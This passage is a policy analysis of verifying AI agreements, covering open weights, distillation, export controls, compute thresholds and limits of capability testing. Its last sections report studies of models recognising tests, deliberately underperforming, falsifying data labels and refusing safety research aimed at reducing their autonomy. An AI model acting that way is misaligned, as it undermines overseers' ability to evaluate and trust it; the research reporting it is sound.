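Publishing a model also ends the developer's control over its use. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and block customers who keep making them. Users of an open model can easily bypass its safeguards because no one controls access, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, which reports on British government research.

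Defenders of open models say a ban would sacrifice their benefits. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts such models, argues that a defense that stops one cyberattack can be reused against millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of advanced models for cyber risk do not appear to cover open ones so far. Washington debated and rejected a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

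If open models were far weaker than closed ones, governments could perhaps ignore them and limit only the most capable systems. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days. Raschka took each open model's score on an index that combines several tests, then found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

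The gap changes with each release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap then grew because a month passed without a better open model. DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, was 130 days behind at its release, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the best open models are further behind those private models than behind the products the companies sell.

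Other measurements show longer gaps. In October 2026, Barry compared models on cybersecurity for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

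Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in its earlier evaluations. The gap was smaller on narrow tasks than on long simulated attacks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune their models to questions they have seen, which would make open models look closer on public tests than they are.

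Most of these estimates fall between two and ten months. If governments restricted access to a dangerous closed model but left open developers alone, they could expect roughly that long before anyone could download something similar. They could use the time to repair vulnerable software, for instance. An agreement meant to last for years would have to include open developers before they published anything it forbade.

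### Distillation: copying without the weights

A developer can also gain some of a stronger rival model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the developer sends the rival model many questions or tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the rival model wrote out its reasoning, the developer may be able to train on that too.

One million answers of 1,000 words each would take up about 6 gigabytes, less than 1 percent of the size of the trillion-parameter model's weights. They would look much like the answers any other customer receives, particularly if the requests came from many accounts. Inspectors at the stronger model's data center would find every copy of the weights in place and no unexplained transfer of a large file. If they examined the new model, they would find different weights, because its developer had trained it separately.

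Distillation is more limited than theft. The new model learns mainly what appears in the original model's answers to the questions asked, and its developer still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on. This makes it hard to judge how much distillation contributes to a new model.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though both companies restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing ones.

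The more Chinese developers' progress depends on distillation, the more an agreement that restricted the best American models might also slow the Chinese ones, which would have less to learn from. An agreement that restricted only transfers of weights would not cover distillation. Covering it would require a way to distinguish a customer who is collecting training material from one who just asks a lot of questions. The American companies hold records that might show the difference, but those records also contain other customers' private requests.

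### Export controls on files

Governments already restrict some transfers of software and knowledge through export controls, which require companies to get a license before sending certain goods abroad. In 2026 Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examined how these rules apply to AI. Many countries base their export controls on the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses.

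The export control lists treat AI as either "software" or "technology". Software may need a license if it is on a list, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a controlled item. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as blueprints, formulas and models. It needs a license only if it is "required" for a controlled item to reach the performance that brought the item under control.

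These rules affect algorithms and training data differently. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely count as "required", even if a developer used them to build a controlled model. Raw training data are not sensitive either, but their purpose becomes clearer as people select and label them. Images in which analysts have marked every type of tank, for example, were probably prepared for military use. Brockmann notes that arms manufacturers often prepare their own data or order them specially, which helps officials recognize the resulting model as a military one.

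A general-purpose model is harder to classify. A company may well need a license to send a targeting program abroad, but may not need one to send a general model that the buyer then adapts for targeting. Separate "catch-all" rules cover unlisted goods, but only for certain destinations and uses, such as chemical weapons or military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. SIPRI concludes that governments could not control every transfer of widely useful models and data without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

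The lists also generally exempt software and information in the public domain, so it can be easier for a developer to publish a model's weights publicly than to send them to one foreign customer. Whether a release qualifies for the exemption may depend on its license and on how a country interprets the rules. Brockmann finds that countries already interpret the existing criteria differently.

Enforcement is harder still because an engineer can upload a file from an office without it passing through customs. Officials have to rely on methods such as specialized audits and digital forensics to discover and prove a transfer. Some companies and researchers do not realize that they are exporting anything. SIPRI recommends that states publish clearer guidance, agree on which uses of AI should trigger controls, and consider listing particular technologies such as facial recognition. These steps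 would help exporters who want to obey the law, but officials would still struggle to detect transfers.

Even well-enforced export controls would give a rival state only limited assurance. Each government applies the controls to its own companies, so a government that wanted to share a model with an ally in secret could grant the license.

### Guarding the weights or limiting the chips

One response is to prevent unauthorized copies. Nuclear inspectors supplement their accounts with seals and cameras, which show whether someone has opened a container or entered a storeroom. Accounts cannot reveal a loss of weights, so inspectors would have to rely entirely on such safeguards. A developer can encrypt the file, restrict who can reach it, and limit how much data may leave the building. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying the one-terabyte model out would take 100 days instead of 13 minutes,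 and someone might notice in that time.

These measures work best against outsiders. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) repeats a warning that AI, being software, can easily leak or be stolen over the internet, but adds that a few companies control much of the technology and know how to protect it. In an agreement between states, however, the company or its government may make the copy, in which case the people guarding the model would work for the party breaking the agreement.

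A rival would therefore want its own monitors on every outgoing connection and at every door of the data center, running almost without interruption. If the monitor on a 10-gigabit link failed for an hour, the link could carry four complete copies of the model, and no later measurement would show it. Inspectors at a plutonium store can measure the plutonium again after a camera fails. The data center monitors might also see customers' data and company secrets, which is another example of the tradeoff between transparency and security.

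Another response is to accept that nobody can count the copies and to control the chips needed to run them. Moonshot AI's experience in July 2026 shows why this could matter. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot could copy the model's weights as often as it liked, but it did not have enough chips to serve everyone who wanted to use the model.

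Limits on chips would restrict large operations much more than small ones. To run quickly, a model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Six chips with 192 gigabytes each can hold the one-terabyte model, and they fit in a single server. Ten thousand such servers would need 60,000 chips, along with buildings and electricity that a government would struggle to hide. Chip controls could therefore help against a state that wanted to run copies of a forbidden model throughout its economy or army, but they would do little against a small group that needed only one copy, for example to plan a cyberattack.

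Publishing the weights also weakens this control, because other organizations can then run the model on their own chips. Krywko suggests this was part of the appeal for Moonshot, since K3 could spread far beyond the company's own computers. Governments that wanted to limit use of the model would have to track chips and cloud customers in every country where someone might host it.

Harack and colleagues prefer controlling which models developers create to controlling how people use them afterward. They argue that agreements hold up better when they cover the sources of power, such as coal and steel, than when they cover the tanks made from them. Preventing a model from being trained also prevents it from being copied. This approach would not help with Ergo or Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public.

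## Rapid evolution: compute thresholds that lose their meaning

A rule against training dangerous models has to specify which training runs it covers before the models exist. Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which the rule applies. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the main legal thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. These thresholds stay the same until someone amends the law, while developers keep learning to build better models with fewer operations.

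### Why regulators count operations

Compute became a stand-in for capability because the two have risen together. Researchers found that models predict text better, in a fairly regular way, as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the operations spent on training. Developers can also work out the operations in advance. For a standard language model, the total is roughly:

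6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the higher threshold.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out what California's legislators want from a legal definition of an advanced model. If possible, developers should know before training whether the definition covers them. The definition should also be simple to apply, and people other than the developer should be able to verify the answer. A capability test fails the first criterion because there is nothing to test until the developer has trained the model. Compute does well on the first two criteria and tolerably on the third, since, as Daley notes, a large training run can leave evidence before the model is finished.

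A high threshold also spares universities and small companies the paperwork. But the threshold uses computation as a proxy for dangerous capability, so it is useful only if a given number of operations keeps producing roughly the same capability. Arms control has used more stable measures. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and an explosion of that size releases as much energy today as it did then.

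### The thresholds in law

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers to begin a year later. A developer can argue that its model is safe despite its size. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on other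 evidence such as its test results or number of users.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, returned to a threshold of 10²⁶, which counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and other changes to the model. The law is in force and, according to the National Law Review, has two levels of duties. Every developer that has trained a model above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new one. The most demanding duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

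The numbers reflect when officials chose them. Outside researchers estimated that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The European threshold therefore covered GPT-4, while the American one would have covered only larger successors. All of these rules bind companies under domestic law. States could also use compute thresholds in a treaty, for example by requiring each other to declare large runs, but the treaty would then have the same weaknesses.

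### What a sixfold gain does to a fixed number

Developers get more from each operation by improving data, model design and training methods. One widely used design, called mixture of experts, sends each token through only part of the model. If the trillion-parameter model above used 50 billion of its parameters for each token, training it on the same text would take about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, one-twentieth as many. It would probably be weaker than a model that used all its parameters for every token, but much stronger than an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

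Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the combined effect of such improvements. They put models' results on many tests onto one scale, to compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given point on the scale fell about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ operations after t years.

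The rate is uncertain, and small differences compound quickly. An earlier study, also led by Ho, found a gain of slightly under threefold a year. The table shows the operations needed at three rates.

| Time from now | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain | Tenfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
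| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 10²³ |

With a sixfold gain a year, the compute needed for the capability falls below California's threshold immediately and below the European one in a little over 15 months. After three years, it is about one and a half times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. By then, a developer that stays just under 10²⁶ operations can build a model that would take more than 2 × 10²⁸ today. Daley makes the same point about treaties, noting that a training run that complies with the limit could still produce what the limit was supposed to prevent.

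Projecting the gain down to small runs may exaggerate it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, mixture of experts saves about 10 percent of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A discovery that helps a leading company with 10²⁶ operations may therefore help someone with 10²³ less, so the figures in the lower rows of the table are less certain, even if the sixfold rate is right for the largest runs.

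### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability.

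Kaplan's statement implies that most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not "frontier models" under California's SB 53, if the company counted operations as the law does. The duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would then not cover them. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained at least one model above the threshold. The European threshold probably covers more of the Claude models, but Kaplan did not give figures for individual models.

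Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had usually been too high. To verify compliance, a rival government without access to Anthropic's records would have to rely on similar estimates. It could wrongly accuse a company of an illegal run, or get used to such errors and dismiss a correct estimate.

The disclosure started an argument on the forum LessWrong about agreements that rely on monitoring compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it very bad news for such agreements. One proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, assuming that monitors would be watching every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If 10²⁶ operations or fewer are enough for a leading model, smaller clusters that nobody watches become dangerous sooner. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" in the disclosure means the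 strongest Claude models could have used more. Nesov guessed that one of them, Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the methods of late 2026 could reproduce it with 10²⁶. Even if that guess is right, an agreement that set its threshold at 3 × 10²⁶ to catch models like Fable 5.0 would already miss a new model of the same strength.

Kaplan's statement is consistent with a large yearly gain but is not enough to confirm that the gain is sixfold. Measuring the rate would require knowing the compute used for two equally capable models from different years.

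OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text grew by about 2 percent a year before the change and 17 percent a year after it.

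Each tenfold increase in compute normally reduces loss by less than the one before, so one would expect the decline to slow down. Either better methods or a sudden increase in compute could explain the acceleration, and the loss figures alone are not enough to tell which. Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the data may show OpenAI catching up. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research within a few months. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have considered it.

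METR has also noticed that two broad indexes of model capability do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. The OpenAI data therefore only weakly support any particular yearly rate, but they do suggest that progress can come in jumps. A threshold adjusted for steady progress would be out of date after a jump.

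### Gains after pretraining

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards good results. SB 53 counts the operations used for reinforcement learning. But if each of these operations adds more capability than one spent on pretraining, two models with the same total can differ widely in capability.

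Other gains require no further training. A user can have a model reason longer before answering, or attempt a task many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 20 percent of its attempts, and the user can test whether each attack works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Neither the model's weights nor the number of operations used to train it has changed.

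A threshold on training compute cannot capture this, because the extra operations happen during inference. Daley considers that limitation one reason training compute will not remain a good stand-in for capability. But repeated attempts help most when the user can easily recognize success, as with software attacks or mathematical proofs, and each answer requires more chips and electricity. A small group could have enough of both for a few important tasks, but not to serve millions of users.

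Distillation creates a similar gap. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers benefits from the compute used to build that model without having to use that much itself. Under the AI Act's recitals, compute used to generate artificial training data counts toward a model's total, which helps when a company trains on answers from its own larger model. It helps much less when the answers come from another developer's model, because the new developer may not know how much compute it took to generate them.

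### Treaty time and development time

Negotiators failed to agree on a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests in 1963, and such a ban required a better way to tell explosions from earthquakes. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together seismologists from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. They worked out how countries could pool their seismic data, and tested their ideas in three international trials, held in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. Its verification system drew on the group's work and is planned to include 337 facilities.

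Daley takes the group as evidence that rivals can test verification methods together before they agree on a treaty. But the work took two decades, even with established arms control institutions around it. The seismologists could take that long because their early measurements were still useful at the end. An explosion in 1996 shook the ground in the same way as one in 1976.

Chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed either, which is why the 1997 inspection procedures have lasted, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They estimate that a cycle of AI development takes 6 to 24 months, so an effort as long as the seismologists' would span 10 to 40 cycles.

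Even the chemical weapons treaty needed an update after the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Member states agreed in November 2019 to add these agents to the treaty's lists. Although few governments had reason to oppose the change, it did not take effect until June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If the compute needed for a given AI capability fell sixfold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 56 in 27 months.

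An AI inspectorate would also struggle to keep the people who could revise its procedures. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits its staff to seven years of service, so it already loses expertise.

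Daley suggests running short rounds of tests that can be revised as the technology changes, starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. AI laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists would test what a monitoring method detects, what secrets it leaks and how soon it gives a warning. This could shorten the technical work considerably, but it would help less with the political work, since governments would still have to decide what to accept.

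GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53, warns that legislating too early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is partly a way to gather evidence in the meantime by making companies disclose how they manage risks.

### Revising the threshold

The simplest fix is to update the threshold regularly. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first review due by January 1, 2027. That is 15 months after the governor signed the law. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, it would fall more than ninefold in that time. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to pass an amendment to change the threshold.

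California has considered faster procedures. SB 1047, an earlier bill, would have had a state agency update the definition each year by regulation, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A draft of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power, but legislators removed it, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months.

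Updating a compute threshold requires deciding whether to raise or lower it. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, notes that better chips and continued investment could push more and more companies past 10²⁶ operations. Legislators would have to raise the threshold to single out the leading developers, but lower it to keep covering a particular dangerous capability. SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require another law.

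Lowering the threshold brings in smaller developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations because it could impose costs on these developers, which he said would favor richer laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's disclosure a few days later makes that comparison doubtful for most Claude models.

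States could write an automatic reduction of the compute threshold into a treaty to avoid negotiating each change, but they would first have to agree on a rate. If they lowered the threshold sixfold a year and efficiency actually rose tenfold a year, the threshold would be 4.6 times too high after three years. If efficiency rose only threefold a year, the threshold would be eight times too low and would cover many harmless runs. To correct the rate, states would need to know how efficient the best developers had become, which is among those developers' most closely guarded secrets. A state that wanted to prove the threshold obsolete might have to reveal how much its own methods had improved.

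Lowering the threshold can account for a steady, measurable gain in training efficiency, but not for gains at inference or for models trained before the threshold changed. It also loses some of the visibility that made compute attractive as a measure. A few hundred leading chips could perform 4.6 × 10²³ operations in about a month, and a run of that size is much easier to hide than one of 10²⁶ operations.

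### Measuring more than compute

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they have become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls loss a good candidate for one such measure and quotes a METR employee who considers it a much better guide than compute alone. If a company learns to train a better model with the same number of operations, the model's loss falls.

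However, loss does not account for reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Rival states would also find loss hard to verify. OpenAI measured it on its own private code, so an outsider could not repeat the measurement. States could agree on a secret sample of text and have inspectors run the test, but a developer trying to stay under the limit could present an earlier or deliberately weakened version of its model. Inspectors also could not run the test until training had begun, although Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

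Some proposed indicators describe the developer instead of the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute among uses. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends independent testing throughout development and a power to cap the use of AI to design its successors. Such indicators and rules could remain relevant even when the number of operations in a training run is no longer a useful measure.

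All of these indicators require much more access than counting chips does. A company might give an evaluator that access under contract, but a state would be far more reluctant to give it to a rival's inspectors. Capability tests can cover reinforcement learning and, if the testers allow enough attempts, some of the gains at inference, but they also have trouble keeping up with AI progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A combination of indicators would probably miss less than compute alone, but it would lose simplicity, which is one of California's criteria.

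### Compute as a limit on research

Compute still matters even as algorithms improve. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Whoever has the most chips can also use the more efficient algorithms, so a state that wants the strongest model at any given time will probably still need a very large training run. Daley defends monitoring such runs in the near term as a source of warning, but does not treat the number of operations as a measure of capability.

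Researchers also need compute to find the efficiency gains, because they have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to:

(research labor)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵

Labor here includes work that AI does. If a company increased its research labor tenfold but kept its compute the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If it increased both tenfold, progress would be ten times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli argues that the main conclusion does not depend on them. That conclusion supports rules that restrict research compute.

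A limit of this kind could slow the efficiency gains that make a threshold outdated, whereas revising the number or measuring capability better would not. It would not prevent gains from using existing models better at inference, or discoveries that need little experimentation. Monitors would have to track a company's experiments as well as its largest runs. A company may divide its research into thousands of small jobs on the same chips that serve its customers, and the jobs that matter most to monitors are likely to contain its most valuable ideas.

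## Opacity: test results as evidence of what a model can do

Compute thresholds are only a proxy for capability, but once a developer has built a model, someone can test it directly. Suppose a state has agreed not to build models that can shut down an electricity grid, and declares that its newest model cannot. As evidence, it offers the results of 1,000 simulated attacks, all of which failed. A rival government has to decide how strong this evidence is.

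The rival faces both secrecy and opacity. The owner keeps the weights, the training methods and most test records to itself, and even with the weights, the rival could not read the model's abilities from them. Open-weight models are opaque without being secret. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and look at every number in it, but nobody can tell from those numbers whether the model could attack a grid. Inspectors given complete access to a laboratory under a treaty would therefore know only as much as its developers, who also have to run tests to find out what their models can do.

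### Why inspectors cannot read the weights

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions, and another programmer can usually work out their purpose. The program that runs a language model is short and consists mostly of multiplication and addition. The model's abilities come from perhaps a trillion weights, whose values no programmer chose. An ability can depend on many weights, each of which can also contribute to many other abilities.

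Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break a model down into parts and concepts that people can understand. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN's independent Scientific Advisory Board, judged these techniques "currently inadequate" for proving to another party how an advanced model works inside. The board thought other things were easier to verify, such as how much compute a developer has, where the chips are, and whether the developer followed its declared safety procedures.

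A year later, Fujimoto and Benz reached much the same conclusion in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They wrote that interpretability methods had not matured enough to provide conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept. A developer can act on a partial explanation of its model's behavior, but this standard is stricter because a government accused of cheating will have its own experts look for another explanation.

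Interpretability could still help inspectors detect a dangerous capability, but not rule one out. If they found a part of the model that clearly handled attacks on grid controllers, they would have grounds for an accusation. If they found no such part, they could not tell whether it was absent or they had failed to recognize it.

### What 1,000 failed attacks show

Inspectors therefore have to judge the model by its behavior. Let p be the chance that any one simulated attack succeeds. The chance that 1,000 attacks in a row all fail is:

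(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If p is 0.3 percent, this comes to about 5 percent, and a higher success rate would make a run of failures even less likely. The rival can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3 percent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n attempts without a success is 3 ÷ n.

Even at this limit, a success rate of 0.3 percent, someone who made 1,000 real attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need about 3 million attempts without a success. If each simulated attack cost $100, the tests would cost $300 million.

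The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the testers built 20 simulated grids and ran 50 attacks on each. If all 50 attacks on a grid have the same result, the 1,000 attempts provide no more information than 20 would, and the upper limit rises from 0.3 percent to about 14 percent.

A more serious problem is that the attempts have to resemble real attacks. A model's performance depends on its instructions, the tools it can use, the time it has, and any further training for the task. A test shows what the model did under one set of conditions, and a determined attacker may create better ones. Companies usually try hard to get high scores, but a state that wants to prove its model harmless has the opposite incentive and could get a low score just by making little effort. Inspectors would therefore want to choose the tasks, write the instructions and run the tests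 themselves.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The number of attempts also affects how capable a model appears. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers grouped the questions into families of four closely related versions.

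The five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they got at least one right answer in every question family. But when Kelly and colleagues required correct answers every time, across repeated tries and related versions, their average fell to 85.8 percent. Among all 18 models, the gap between the most lenient score and the strictest ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

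Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 3 percent chance of error on each question would answer four in a row correctly only 89 percent of the time. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so the figures do not show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with text.

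The score an inspector needs depends on what the state has declared. If the state declares that its model cannot attack a grid, one success in many attempts disproves the claim, and a failure on the first try means little. If the declaration is that the model always refuses to attack a grid, the strict score matters, because 97 refusals out of 100 would not meet that claim. In either case, a developer could report an impressive single-try score and omit the one the inspector needs.

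### Models that recognize a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Several recent models can sometimes tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This affects tests of behavior, because a model might behave well only when it appears to be observed. It also affects tests of capability, because a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly.

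*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute studied this problem in four models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had each model act as a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model played the users and produced the computer system's responses. The assistant had to help with safety research, for example by summarizing experimental results, and each task gave it opportunities to sabotage the work. In some scenarios, the research would change the tested model itself.

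Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some cases, but people reviewed a sample and found only false alarms. The pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, particularly with research meant to reduce models' autonomy. When a model refuses a task, inspectors cannot tell from the test whether the model could have done it.

The researchers also counted how often the models mentioned, without being asked, that they might be in a test. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 percent of cases when it answered directly and 17.1 percent when it reasoned first. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 percent. These counts may understate how often the models recognized a test, because a model could recognize one without mentioning it.

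To find out how models recognized the tests, the researchers used the simulation to recreate tasks from records of their colleagues' everyday work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They then showed models a real record beside a simulated one and asked which came from a test. The models did little better than guessing on these everyday tasks, with the best one right 62 percent of the time, but they identified the simulation much more reliably in the sabotage scenarios. So the simulated workplace was fairly convincing, and the unusual tasks made the models suspicious.

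Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, because many of the most serious risks arise in situations that models have probably not yet encountered in real use. The same would apply to a simulated attack on a grid. They say a test is still informative if the same task would raise suspicion in real use. But they caution that they might have missed a tendency to sabotage, since a model could hold back until it was very confident it would not be caught.

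Some more recent results are hard to use because models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* summarizes the company's tests of models for deception and sabotage. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41 to 51 percent of samples, GPT-6 Astra also mentioned that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days to test it. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way about how the model would behave.

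Evidence that models deliberately underperform is more mixed. Apollo Research found this behavior in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and before that in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In March 2026, it reported low rates in GPT-5.4. Developers also check for it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on test recognition and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

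A model's test behavior can be misleading even if the model isn't hiding anything. Apollo Research reported in July 2026 that reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to do whatever they expect a grader to reward. Such a model might behave well in an inspection because the inspection resembles its training, but behave differently in real use, where there is no apparent grader.

These findings make the statistical limit less meaningful. If a model recognized every test of a grid attack and failed each one on purpose, inspectors could run a million attempts without learning its real success rate, because repeating a test reduces only random error.

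### What written reasoning leaves out

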